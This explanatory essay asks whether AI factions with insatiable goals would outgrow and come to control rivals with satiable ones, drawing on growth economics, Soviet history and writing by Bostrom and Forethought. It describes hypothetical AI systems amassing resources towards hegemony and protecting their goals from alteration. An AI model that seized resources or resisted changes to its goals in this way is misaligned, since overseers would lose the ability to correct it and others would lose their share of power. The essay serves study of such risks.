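# Satiable and insatiable goals among rival AI factions: does the faction that reinvests most win?

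## What is a satiable goal, and why might it affect how fast an AI faction grows?

An AI faction is a group of AI systems that share goals, hold resources in common and act as one party towards others. Resources are anything the systems can use, such as chips, energy, factories, money or, in the more speculative writing, planets and stars. If several factions existed and wanted different things, they would compete. According to what this report calls the selection argument, a faction that always wants more will reinvest more of its output in growth than a faction that can get enough, so it will outgrow such rivals and end up in control.

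The scenario is hypothetical. As far as anyone knows, no group of AI systems owns an economy and reinvests the proceeds for a goal of its own, so most of the evidence is theory or analogy with human economies and biology.

The philosopher Bostrom (2024) raises the possibility of rival AI factions in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft manuscript. If developers try and fail to give AI systems the goals they intended, the AIs might end up with several competing, resource-hungry goals. Or nearly all the failures might go wrong in the same direction, leaving the AIs with much less to fight about. Bostrom does not say which is likelier. He does point out that AIs can still conflict when their goals are worded identically. If every existing AI wants high reward for itself, a newcomer that also wants high reward for itself does the others little good. Members of a faction therefore have to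 want the same outcome, not just have goals that read the same.

### Satiable and insatiable goals

A goal is satiable if resources beyond some level add little or no value for its holder. It is insatiable if more resources always add value, in the simplest case in proportion to their amount. For example, wanting as many paperclips or happy minds as possible is insatiable because more resources can always produce more of them. Wanting a good house and enough food is satiable because a limited amount of resources is enough to provide both.

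The happy minds example shows that an insatiable goal need not be stupid or wicked. Total utilitarianism, the moral view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, is insatiable in the same way. The research organisation Forethought uses the risk-neutral form of total utilitarianism as the standard example of a view with no upper limit on value, because enough happy people could produce any amount of it.

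Three curves help to fix the idea. Suppose a faction might hold 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 units of resources.

- If value is proportional to resources, the four holdings are worth 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The last unit is as welcome as the first.
- If value flattens, each further unit adds less than the one before. With a square-root curve the holdings are worth 1, about 3, 10 and about 32.
- If value is flat after a threshold of 10 units, the holdings are worth 1, 10, 10 and 10. Beyond the threshold the faction has no use for more, at least as far as this goal goes.

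A flattening curve can describe either a satiable or an insatiable goal. A square-root curve has no ceiling, so a faction with that curve always gains from more resources, and its goal is strictly insatiable. Other curves climb ever more slowly towards a ceiling. More resources always add some value there too, but the gains soon become too small to matter, so it makes sense to call the goal satiable. Forethought also notes that value without an upper limit may rise faster than resources, in proportion to them, or more slowly. Satiability is therefore a matter of degree, and the selection argument depends only on some factions having less satiable goals than others.

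In the manuscript, Bostrom uses the terms "resource-satiable" and "resource-hungry". He thinks human values look quite resource-satiable, because people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. A faction that values resources in proportion to their amount would be indifferent between the two, since 1% of 100 is 1. So anyone who strongly prefers the sure galaxy gets diminishing value from additional galaxies.

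That test is useful, but it detects caution about large gambles, which comes with any bent curve, rather than whether a faction ever stops wanting more. A faction with the square-root curve would value the gamble at 1% of 10, or 0.1, and the sure galaxy at 1. It would take the sure galaxy and still want the other ninety-nine.

### Awkward cases

Some desires have no fixed level at which they are satisfied, because they depend on what others have. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours' situation, and Keynes thought growing wealth might soon meet these. People feel relative needs only if meeting those needs lifts them above their fellows. He thought relative needs, which come from a "desire for superiority", might well be insatiable, "for the higher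 the general level, the higher still are they". Bostrom (2024) quotes Keynes on this point in *Deep Utopia*, a book about life after machines have made human labour obsolete.

Applied to AI factions, Keynes's distinction means that a modest-sounding goal can be insatiable at every level of wealth. A faction that wants a good house can stop once it has one, but a faction that wants a better house than any rival's has to keep going for as long as its rivals do. Two factions with that second goal cannot both succeed, however rich they become. Keynes was writing about people, though, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper on the motives of advanced artificial agents, warns against assuming that machines share human social motives, because evolution gave social animals a concern with reputation and competition that an artificial mind need not have. A faction might still want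 to stay ahead for a practical reason, such as safety from attack.

Mixtures of satiable and insatiable goals are probably more common than pure cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, discuss such mixtures in *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to their book (If Anyone Builds It). A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but people on land do not stockpile oxygen canisters, so the desire for oxygen is satiable. Most people also want the world to be better, and that desire has no obvious end, which makes their combined desires insatiable. By the same reasoning, an AI with many goals is insatiable overall if even one of those goals is.

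This claim is right about spare resources. A faction might get one point of value for each of its first 10 units of resources, plus a thousandth of a point for every unit it holds. Once it has 10 units, only the small insatiable part of its goals determines what it does with any surplus. But that doesn't tell us how much the faction would give up to get the surplus. It would need about 10,000 more units to make up for losing its first 10. Such a faction would expand when expansion carries little risk, but might behave like a contented one when expansion is dangerous. Both this faction and the paperclip maximiser are insatiable, but they are not equally formidable.

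Some goals look satiable but may not be. Bostrom's example in the 2012 paper is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each round adds less confidence than the last, but the agent will keep acquiring resources if it gives up nothing by doing so and has nothing better to do. An agent that cares only about its home planet could likewise use distant matter to build defences around the planet, or computers to work out how best to run it. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example of an AI that wants one car to be red and uses its surplus resources to make sure that nobody ever paints it blue.

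These examples depend heavily on what an agent loses by continuing to pursue its goal. Bostrom's paperclip agent keeps going because it loses nothing relevant by doing so, but an agent with rivals usually would lose something. Not everyone expects AI goals to be insatiable. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* starts from the premise that some unintended AI preferences take few resources to satisfy.

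### Terms for growth

The reinvestment rate, written s, is the share of a faction's output that goes into producing more output later. The faction consumes the rest, which here means spending it directly on what the goal values: paperclips, happy minds, the house. Keynes gives a handy illustration. Britain's foreign investments in 1930 earned about 6½% a year. The British brought half of this home and enjoyed it, and left the other half abroad to accumulate. Their reinvestment rate was therefore one half, and the investments grew at half of 6½%, or 3¼% a year. Keynes traced the whole sum of £4 billion back to £40,000 of Francis Drake's plunder, which Queen Elizabeth invested after his return in 1580. By his reckoning each pound had become £100,000. (Compounding at exactly 3¼% for 350 years gives nearer £73,000, which hardly spoils the point.)

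Time preference, written ρ, is the rate at which a faction discounts later benefits relative to present ones. At a ρ of 5% a year, a benefit 14 years away counts for about half as much as the same benefit today. At a ρ of zero, the two count equally. Impatience does not necessarily stop expansion. Bostrom imagines an agent deciding today whether to launch one more space probe 100 million years from now. Discounting reduces the present value of whatever the probe will gather to almost nothing, but it reduces the value of the resources used in the launch by the same factor, so the decision is much the same as it would be for a launch today.

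Curvature, written η, measures how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as consumption rises. In economists' most common formula, an extra unit is worth c^(−η) to a faction already consuming c. When η is 0, an extra unit is always worth the same, and value is proportional to resources. When η is 1, each doubling of consumption halves the value of an extra unit, and when η is 2, each doubling cuts it to a quarter. The square-root curve has an η of one half. Total value has a ceiling only when η is greater than 1. The curve that goes flat at a threshold doesn't fit this formula, because the value of an extra unit drops to zero all at once at the threshold.

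Curvature, which describes how much a faction can use, is easy to confuse with time preference, which describes how soon it wants to use it. The selection argument depends on keeping them separate. A faction may want only a little and be willing to wait a million years for it, while another may want everything immediately.

A faction's resource share is the fraction of all the factions' combined resources that it holds. Suppose one faction holds 60 units and a second holds 40. The first consumes everything it produces and stays at 60, while the second reinvests and grows to 90. The first faction's share falls from 60% to 40%, even though it has lost no resources.

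In that example, the balance between the two goals shifted through sorting, a change in resource shares among factions whose goals stay fixed. In goal evolution, the goals themselves change as successors with altered goals arise and the faster-growing ones spread. The two processes can produce similar-looking worlds, but only goal evolution can introduce goals that no faction started with.

Bostrom suggests that goals might stay fixed because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, which gives it a reason to protect them from alteration. But he lists exceptions, such as an agent that rewrites its goals so that others can trust it in a deal, or that discards a part of them that is unlikely to matter enough to justify storing it. Even an agent that tries to protect its goals might fail to preserve them through every round of copying and redesign.

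### The selection argument

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows:

1. Factions differ in appetite: some have satiable goals and others have insatiable ones.
2. Hungrier factions reinvest a larger share of what they produce.
3. A higher reinvestment rate compounds into a larger resource share.
4. A larger resource share eventually becomes control.
5. Nothing else offsets the advantage.

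It follows that the faction with the largest appetite ends up in control.

Factions could differ in appetite (premise 1). Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. But the thesis is about which minds could exist, and it gives no estimate of which ones developers will build. Developers might aim for small appetites on purpose. Bostrom suggests in the 2024 manuscript that it could be technically easier to give a superintelligence a highly satiable goal than to align it fully with what humans want. Even so, the starting mix of appetites might not last if natural selection pushes AI goals towards growth.

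The argument depends mostly on premise 2, the claim that hungrier factions reinvest more. Instrumental convergence, Bostrom's other thesis in the 2012 paper, gives a reason to doubt it. Resources are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals will all tend to seek them, and a faction with a small appetite might reinvest as much as one with a large appetite. Two questions follow. The first is whether a satiable goal leads to a lower reinvestment rate. The second is whether a patient faction could grow first and consume later, and how it would then fare against a faction that wants growth for its own sake.

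The step from reinvestment to resource share (premise 3) is arithmetic, but we still need to find out how much a higher reinvestment rate matters and over how long. The step from share to control (premise 4) is harder. Control here means hegemony, where one faction can impose its will on all the others combined. A faction with 60% of the resources does not automatically have hegemony, and it may never gain it if more easily satisfied rivals can contain it or reach a deal with it.

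Premise 5 is the strong assumption that nothing else offsets the advantage. Resistance from rivals might offset it, and so might a rival's head start. An insatiable faction might also risk losing everything, since a faction that values resources in strict proportion to their quantity has no objection to staking all of them on a fair double-or-nothing bet. Bostrom's case for unlimited expansion mainly concerns a single superintelligence with no serious rivals, and he says the same reasons may not hold for agents competing with others of similar power. If competitors have already taken the accessible resources, an agent that starts late may have nowhere left to expand, however much it wants to. He adds that strategic considerations complicate the picture further "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

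## How much does a higher reinvestment rate matter?

If one faction reinvests more than another, for whatever reason, we can call it the thriftier faction. We don't call it the one with the larger appetite, because thrift and appetite may turn out to be different things. How far the thriftier faction gets ahead depends mainly on whether the return on an extra unit of resources stays the same, falls or rises as a faction grows. The strength of the selection argument differs greatly among these three cases.

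### Constant returns

The simplest assumption is that every unit of resources yields the same output however many units the faction has. Write K for a faction's resources and A for the yearly output of each unit. The faction produces AK a year and reinvests the share s of it, so its resources grow at the rate

dK/dt = sAK.

This is exponential growth: after t years the faction has exp(sAt) times what it began with. For two factions with reinvestment rates s₁ and s₂, the ratio of their resources changes over the same period by the factor

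exp((s₁ − s₂)At).

How fast one faction outgrows another depends here only on the difference between their reinvestment rates. The ratio of their resources grows exactly as fast when they reinvest 20% and 10% as when they reinvest 100% and 90%.

The calculations here use A = 0.693 a year, the natural logarithm of 2, so a faction that reinvests everything doubles its resources every year. Such growth would be extraordinary by historical standards, but it is in line with some speculative estimates. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) estimates that machines, factories and robots would double about once a year after AGI arrives, meaning AI that can do both the mental and the physical work that people do. Forethought adds that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth by much.

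| Reinvestment rates | Ratio after 10 years, from an equal start | Years for the thriftier faction to go from 1% of the total to half | Years for it to erase a rival's tenfold head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 99% | 1.07 | 663 | 332 |
| 100% and 90% | 2 | 66 | 33 |
| 100% and 50% | 32 | 13 | 7 |

If a faction with 1% of the total reinvests 100% and a rival with the other 99% reinvests 90%, the smaller faction takes about 66 years to catch up. The ratio of its resources to its rival's has to grow 99-fold, which takes about 6.6 doublings, and at these rates each doubling takes ten years. If resources doubled every month instead of every year, catching up would take five and a half years.

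Shares move slowly at first. In the same example, the small faction takes 66 years to grow from 1% to half, and 35 of those years pass before it reaches 10%. It needs another 66 years to get from half to 99%. So a faction that is bound to win may look unimportant for a long time.

All this assumes that both factions get the same output from each unit. A modest productivity advantage can outweigh a lower reinvestment rate, because growth depends on sA, the share of output reinvested times the output per unit. A faction that reinvests 90% but gets 12% more out of each unit will outgrow a rival that reinvests everything. Wear makes less difference, because it doesn't affect how the ratio between the factions changes if both lose machines at the same rate. It does slow each faction's growth: if 5% of its machines wear out every year, a faction has to reinvest about 7% of its output to keep the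 same number.

The assumption that each faction consumes a constant share of its output is more important. Some satiable goals require a constant amount instead, since a good house costs much the same however rich its owner becomes. Suppose a faction with 100 units spends 1 unit a year on its goal forever and reinvests the rest. Its reinvestment rate begins at about 98.6% and climbs towards 100% as the faction grows. A rival that starts level and never consumes anything will pull ahead, but its lead will level off at about 1.5%. A faction with a small, fixed level of consumption can therefore stay close to its rival. It keeps falling further behind only if its consumption grows in proportion to its wealth, or if it stops trying to grow once it has enough.

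### Diminishing returns in separate economies

Most production needs something that the producer can't make more of. In human economies this has mainly been labour, because a factory can turn out more machines but not more workers to run them. Weil, in *Physical Capital*, a chapter of his textbook on economic growth, sets out the standard treatment, a model that the economist Robert Solow created in 1956. Output is

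Y = AK^α L^(1−α),

where K is capital, L is labour, A now stands for productivity in general, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Raising capital by 1% raises output by about α%. In a competitive economy α also equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. That share averages 0.35 across the 53 countries in Weil's sample, so he uses one third.

Each year the economy invests sY and loses a fixed fraction of its capital to wear. If capital doubles, the losses double too, but with α at one third output and investment go up by only 26%. Sooner or later wear uses up all the investment and growth stops. A higher reinvestment rate raises the level at which this happens, but it can't keep growth going. Once two separate economies with the same productivity have both reached their final levels, the ratio of their outputs per worker is

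(s₁/s₂)^(α/(1−α)).

With α at one third the exponent is one half. In Weil's example, a country that invests 20% of its output ends up twice as rich per worker as a country that invests 5%. A twofold difference in reinvestment rates gives a ratio of only 1.4, and rates of 100% and 90% give 1.05. The thriftier economy gets a 5% lead and keeps it, but the lead never grows. (The gap in capital is wider than the gap in output, because the extra machines yield less than the others. A twofold difference in rates gives 2.8 times the capital.)

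In this setting, a head start in capital disappears, because economies with the same reinvestment rate converge on the same level wherever they begin. A head start in the fixed input is permanent, however. A faction with a tenth of its rival's labour would have to reinvest at a hundred times the rival's rate to match its output, which is possible only if the rival reinvests 1% or less.

The model predicts that countries that save more have higher output per worker. Bernanke and Gürkaynak recount in *Is Growth Exogenous?* that Mankiw, Romer and Weil found this tendency in 1992. The relation is loose, though, and may arise partly because wealth makes saving easier. When Weil compares predicted with actual incomes, the correlation is only 0.17. Based on investment rates, the model predicts that the Central African Republic would have 63% of American income per worker, but it had 1.9%. Something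 other than investment, perhaps productivity, explains most of the difference between rich and poor countries, and the same could be true of AI factions.

### The Soviet test

The Soviet Union is closer to a contest between factions, because its government held consumption down to catch up with a larger rival. *Soviet Economic Growth*, Ofer's 1988 survey, reports that consumption fell from 73% of output in 1928 to 55% in 1980, typically at least ten points below the share in other countries. The policy worked for decades, as the Soviet economy grew from about a quarter of the size of the American one in 1928 to half its size in 1965 and about 60% in 1977. Allen, in *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, ranks it just behind Japan among the developing economies of the twentieth century and credits planning with its rapid accumulation of capital.

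By Ofer's estimates, Soviet growth then fell from 5.7% a year in the 1950s to 2.0% in the early 1980s, by which time the Soviet Union had stopped gaining on the United States. Meanwhile, investment rose from 15% of output in 1950 to over 30% in 1985, according to *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy* (Popov 2006). Ofer has it levelling off at 27–29% from about 1960. On either estimate, the Soviet Union was getting less and less growth from the same or a higher reinvestment rate.

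The best-known explanation comes from Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*. They argue that the extra output from each additional unit of capital fell unusually fast, because Soviet industry was bad at using machines in place of workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Solow's formula has an elasticity of 1 built into it. If the elasticity is well below 1, piling up machines while the workforce stays the same soon becomes nearly useless. Popov reproduces Easterly and Fischer's figures, which give average yearly growth in percent:

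| Period | Output per worker | Capital per worker | Productivity, if elasticity is 1 | Productivity, if elasticity is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–59 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 1960–69 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 1970–79 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 1980–87 | 1.4 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 1.1 |

The last two columns are rival readings of the same history. If Soviet industry could replace workers with machines fairly easily, its technical progress must have dried up. If it couldn't, technical progress may have continued at a steady rate of about 1.1% while new machines added less and less to output. Some evidence supports the second reading. Popov cites an estimate by a Soviet planning specialist that about a quarter of industry's capital stock in the late 1980s had no workers to operate it. In machine-building there were 63 workers for every 100 machines.

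Economists have argued about these estimates ever since. *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (Beare, 2008) found a statistical error that had substantially changed the results. *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?* (Saul, 2017) explains that the original equations let the level of technology jump abruptly between decades. Correcting this raised the estimated elasticity from 0.37 to 0.75, with a much larger margin of error, and made productivity growth decline steeply. According to Simon's summary of Beare's position in *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, the data are so poor that we can learn almost nothing about the elasticity from them. *Reply to Brendan Beare* (Easterly and Fischer, 2008) accepts the criticism but reports that a modified model still gives a low elasticity. *Productivity versus elasticity* (Nakamura, 2015) finds an even lower elasticity,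 about 0.25, together with falling productivity growth, and considers it reasonable to blame both.

Others put more weight on how the Soviet Union used its capital. Popov thinks planners built new plants when they should have replaced old equipment, because replacing it meant stopping production and missing a target. More than 70% of gross investment in Soviet industry went into expansion, compared with 40–50% in American manufacturing, so Soviet machinery got older. Allen (2001) blames bad investment decisions and the diversion of research to the military. Kukić (2023), in *Technical change and the postwar slowdown in Soviet economic growth*, finds strong gains in the efficiency of labour for most of the postwar period, which suggests the efficiency of capital as a possible cause of the slowdown.

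I don't think the selection argument needs this dispute settled.

Whichever account is right, the yield on new capital limited how much growth the Soviet Union could get from a high reinvestment rate. Heavy investment alone doesn't explain the slowdown, because capital outgrew output to a similar degree in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which kept growing rapidly for three or four decades.

### When machines replace labour

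If AI systems and robots can do everything that people do, an AI faction might never run short of workers, because its factories can produce more. Inputs that used to count as labour in Solow's formula then count as capital, so α rises. If α reaches 1, the formula becomes the constant-returns equation again, and the advantage of reinvesting more compounds without limit.

| α | Final output ratio, one faction reinvesting twice the other's share | Final output ratio, rates of 100% and 90% |
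|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 512 | 2.6 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The figure of 512 describes where two economies end up, and they get there very slowly. If 5% of capital wears out each year, an economy with α at one third covers half the remaining distance to its final level in about 21 years. With α at 0.9, it takes about 140 years. Over the first ten years, the difference from constant returns is smaller. If two factions start with equal capital and the same initial yield as before, but reinvest at rates of 100% and 50%, the ratio of their capital after ten years, ignoring wear, is 32 under constant returns, about 10 with α at 0.9, and about 2 with α at one third.

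One argument that α could get that high comes from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. It argues that fast enough automation would give increasing returns to capital and technology alone. It also takes seriously the objection that a few tasks nobody manages to automate could hold back everything else. Davidson also wrote the Forethought piece, so the two sources don't support the idea independently.

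Even if labour no longer limits growth, another input may. Weil records that farmland fell from 64% of Britain's wealth in 1688 to 3% in 1958, as machines replaced land as the main input after labour. He notes that some observers expect natural resources to become the bottleneck again. Energy, minerals or suitable sites could limit the growth of AI factions as the supply of workers did in the Soviet Union, and α would then fall after a period of very fast growth.

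### One shared market

In the Solow comparison, each faction invests only in its own economy, so the one that saves more drives down its own returns while its rival's returns stay high. This keeps the gap between the factions small.

When the factions instead invest in the same market, both earn the same return, r, on each unit of capital. If a faction's only income comes from capital and it reinvests a share s of that income, its wealth grows at the rate sr before depreciation. For two such factions, the ratio of the first's wealth to the second's grows at (s₁ − s₂)r. As capital accumulates, r falls, but it falls for both factions, so their shares of wealth keep moving apart as long as r is positive.

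Suppose again that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that one faction reinvests all its income while the other reinvests half. The first faction eventually owns nearly all the capital, and total capital stops growing when the return has fallen to 5%, just enough to replace what wears out. At that return, the second faction replaces only half of what it loses, so its capital shrinks by 2.5% a year and halves every 28 years. If the two factions had separate economies, with equal labour and α at one third, the second faction's output would instead settle at about 70% of the first's.

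So trade could make a faction richer for a while and still leave it to lose its share in the long run. Owning something scarce would protect the faction. If it has land, a mine or a good site for solar panels, it can charge rent, and that income doesn't depend on how much it saves. Rent may even rise as its rival accumulates capital and needs more places to put it.

### Increasing returns and the value of a head start

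Forethought considers a world in which growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. More output pays for more AI labour, which produces still more output and also discovers better technology. To illustrate, Forethought uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting size of the economy and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. After a time of 1/(kY₀) the equation gives infinite output, which only means that it has stopped describing anything real and that some physical limit must have taken over by then.

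Forethought's equation doesn't include a reinvestment rate. If growth is also proportional to that rate, s, a faction's growth rate becomes skY, and the faction with the larger product of s and starting size wins. A faction that starts with 60 units and reinvests 90% has a product of 54, while one that starts with 40 units and reinvests everything has a product of 40. The larger faction therefore grows faster from the start, and its lead keeps widening. When its size approaches infinity, the smaller one has only about 154 units. Under constant returns, the smaller faction would have caught up after about six years and eventually won.

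In the example, the head start decides the contest only if doubling a faction's resources raises its growth rate by more than about 20%. If returns increase less strongly than that, the faction that reinvests more still wins. In Forethought's equation, doubling resources raises the growth rate by 100%.

Size is also less of an advantage if the smaller parties can combine. Forethought points out that when countries trade, the size that matters is the trading bloc's. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow alone, the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks a country could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable rise would take the United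 States to about 70%.

Leaked knowledge would narrow the gap, because copying a technology is easier than inventing it. Forethought finds this objection the most convincing. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks would stop once AI systems do the sensitive research and no human knows the secrets. On that view, even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Neither side has much evidence, because no economy has ever grown this way.

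### When the contest is too short

Under constant returns, the time that a thriftier faction needs to catch up is

T × log₂(H)/(s₁ − s₂),

where T is the doubling time at full reinvestment and H is the rival's head start as a multiple. If something settles the contest sooner than that, thrift doesn't decide it. Suppose that resources double yearly and the matter is settled within five years. A gap of ten percentage points in reinvestment rates then improves the thriftier faction's position by a factor of 1.4, and a gap of fifty points by a factor of 5.7. Neither is enough to overcome a tenfold head start.

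Forethought considers a contest with a deadline of this kind. An AI company has a temporary monopoly on the best systems and wants to own more than half the world's physical capital before its rivals catch up. On generous assumptions, it has acquired $1 trillion of capital and has nine months left. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company's capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion in time. Forethought first thought such rapid growth unlikely, though a later note to the piece describes it as more plausible. If the company's capital doubled only once a year, even reinvesting everything wouldn't be enough, because its capital would not double even once in nine months.

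Growth can be limited by resources as well as by time. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so an economy that already used all the sunlight falling on the planet could grow about a billionfold, or only 30 doublings, before it used the sun's whole output. Forethought argues that laggards can catch up once growth stops at the limits of technology, but that a leader who has claimed the solar system's resources by then could make its lead permanent.

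If shares do freeze at that point, 30 doublings may be too few for the faction that reinvests most to win. Under constant returns, a faction that reinvests 100% while its rival reinvests 90% ends up with about 89% of the total if the two start level, but only about 9% if it starts with 1%. If the rival reinvests 50% instead, the faction that starts with 1% ends up with more than 99.9%.

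## Does a satiable goal lead to a lower reinvestment rate?

The calculations so far took each faction's reinvestment rate as given. But the selection argument also depends on factions with less satiable goals choosing higher rates, and it isn't obvious that they would. Economists' standard method for working out how much an agent with a particular goal will save supports the argument for some satiable goals. But it barely constrains the reinvestment rate for the simplest kind, a goal that a fixed amount of resources meets in full.

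### The Ramsey rule

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. His reasoning also applies to a faction.

Suppose a faction can consume a unit of output now or reinvest it for a year at a return r of 5%. If it waits, it will have 1.05 units, but each unit will be worth less to it for two reasons. It discounts later benefits, here at a rate ρ of 1% a year, and it will be richer by then. If its consumption grows by 2% a year and its curvature η is 2, being richer lowers the value of an extra unit by about 4% a year. The 5% return offsets the combined 5% loss, so the faction can't do better by consuming earlier or later. If the return were larger than the loss, the faction would consume less now and more later, so its consumption would grow faster, until the two balanced.

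The best plan therefore satisfies r = ρ + ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption. Rearranged, this is the Ramsey rule:

g = (r − ρ)/η.

If the return stays constant, the faction's resources grow at the same rate as its consumption. Reinvesting a share s of its income makes them grow at sr, so its reinvestment rate is g/r. With r at 0.693, the rate at which full reinvestment doubles resources every year, the rule gives these reinvestment rates:

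| | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.01 | no best plan | 98.6% | 49% | 25% |
| ρ = 0.2 | no best plan | 71% | 36% | 18% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 56% | 28% | 14% | 7% |

In every row, factions with more sharply curved goals reinvest less. Value has a ceiling when η is above 1, so a goal with an η of 2 counts as satiable. A patient faction with that goal reinvests half as much as a patient faction with an η of 1. If the two started with equal resources, the faction with an η of 1 would have about 30 times as much as the other after ten years. This supports the selection argument's second premise.

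Impatience matters less here than curvature, because its effect depends on how large ρ is relative to the return. A faction with an η of 1 and a ρ of 4% would reinvest 20% of its income at a return of 5%, but 94% at a return of 69.3%. In a very fast-growing economy, then, moderately impatient factions reinvest nearly as much as patient ones with the same curvature, while differences in curvature matter as much as ever.

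A faction that only wants to keep its share can do so without reinvesting everything. *Frank Ramsey and the Rate of Interest* gives the same fraction, g/r, for family fortunes, where g is now the growth rate of the whole economy. A family that reinvests g/r of its capital income keeps pace with everyone else. If the economy grew by 35% a year and capital returned 69.3%, the family would need to reinvest about half.

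Ramsey's original version leaves out time preference and assumes a maximum possible rate of enjoyment, which he called bliss, so it in effect describes a perfectly patient party with a satiable goal. His rule is that saving, multiplied by the value of an extra unit of consumption, should equal the shortfall from bliss. With an η of 2, the shortfall at a consumption of c is 1/c and an extra unit is worth 1/c². Saving must therefore equal c, which means the nation saves half its income at every level of wealth and at any positive return. By the same calculation, a perfectly patient faction with any η above 1 reinvests 1/η of its income, so patience alone doesn't close the gap with a rival that has a lower η.

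When such a faction consumes 1,000 units a year, an extra unit is worth a millionth of what it was worth at a consumption of 1. The faction still consumes half its income, because the only alternative in the model is to consume it later, when an extra unit will be worth even less. If resources had some other use, such as protection, a rich faction would soon prefer that use to more consumption. The 49% in the table is therefore least reliable for the richest factions.

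### When waiting always pays

The table has no entry for a patient faction with an η of 0.5, the square-root curve, because this faction has no best plan. To follow the Ramsey rule, it would have to reinvest 197% of its income forever, which is impossible.

Suppose a faction's value is proportional to its resources, and it can consume one unit now, two next year or four the year after. At a ρ of 1%, waiting another year always looks better to it. But a faction that always waits never consumes anything, which is the worst possible plan. In a related case, Potužák, an economist who draws on work by Olson and Bailey, describes how compounding likewise pushes present consumption down to almost nothing and postpones all income to infinity.

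With a constant return, a best plan exists only if ρ is greater than (1 − η)r. At a return of 69.3%, a faction with the square-root curve needs a ρ above 35%. This threshold depends on how production works. Koopmans found that in a simple growth model with diminishing returns, a best plan exists for any discount rate down to zero, because endless postponement stops being worthwhile.

Physical limits would probably have the same effect on AI factions. *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction (2025)* models an economy in which output is proportional to capital until a scarce resource caps it. If people are very patient, the best policy is to invest first, reach the cap in a finite time and consume steadily from then on. The selection argument is strongest for a patient paperclip maximiser in a finite region of space, which by analogy would have a definite plan to reinvest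 practically everything until growth ran out.

But this depends on patience. In the same model, extremely impatient people stop investing and run down what they have. A faction that values resources in strict proportion to their amount does the same if its ρ is higher than the return. It would turn everything it owns into paperclips today, so its reinvestment rate is zero even though its goal is completely insatiable.

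### A faction that already has enough

Suppose a faction needs exactly one unit of consumption a year and gets nothing from a second. At a return of 69.3%, it can live on 1.44 units of resources forever. If it holds 10 units, its income is 6.93. If it consumes one unit and reinvests the other 5.93, its reinvestment rate is 86%. With 100 units the rate is 98.6%, the same as for the patient faction with an η of 1, and with more than 100 units it is higher than that faction's.

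All this assumes that the satiated faction reinvests its surplus. It consumes very little of its income, but its goal is met equally well if it leaves the rest idle or gives it away. So if we know only that a faction's goal is satiable, we can't tell whether it will reinvest 98.6%, 49% or nothing.

A faction that is indifferent to its surplus can keep it for quite small reasons, such as insurance. To be sure of its yearly unit even after losing 99% of what it owns, the faction needs 144 units rather than 1.44, and for a loss of 99.9% it needs 1,443. Each further tenfold increase covers only rarer disasters, but a faction with no other use for the surplus has little reason to refuse the extra cover.

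A faction that holds a fixed reserve may not survive in the long run. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey of whether markets eliminate irrational firms and investors, describes a result by Dutta and Radner about firms with random profits. A firm that maximises the expected present value of its dividends lets its retained earnings grow to some limit and pays out the rest. A long enough run of losses will then bankrupt it, and such a run eventually comes. Firms that follow other rules and don't cap their reserves have some chance of surviving forever. A satiated faction that stops growing is in a similar position to the firm that caps its reserves. If each year has a 10% chance of being bad and the faction's reserve covers five bad years in a row, it will meet six in a row roughly once in a million years. That risk hardly matters to a firm, but it could matter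 to an AI faction that cares about the far future.

The faction may also be unsure how much is enough. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that its goal takes 1,000 units a year, it has a reason to grow a thousandfold. If it has armed rivals, the amount it needs for defence depends on what they have, so even a faction with a modest goal could keep growing as long as its rivals do.

Whether a satiable goal lowers the reinvestment rate also depends on how many resources expansion takes. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could colonise much of the universe by building and launching just one self-copying probe, so expansion could be worthwhile even if it added very little value. He adds that agents without such technology may find that acquiring more resources isn't worth the investment.

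Discounting can also stop expansion. In Bostrom's earlier example of the space probe, the launch date doesn't affect whether a faction should launch, but the delay between launch and return does. Suppose a probe uses one unit of resources and returns a million units after 1,000 years, which is a return of about 1.4% a year. If value is proportional to resources, a faction with a ρ of 1% would send the probe and a faction with a ρ of 2% wouldn't.

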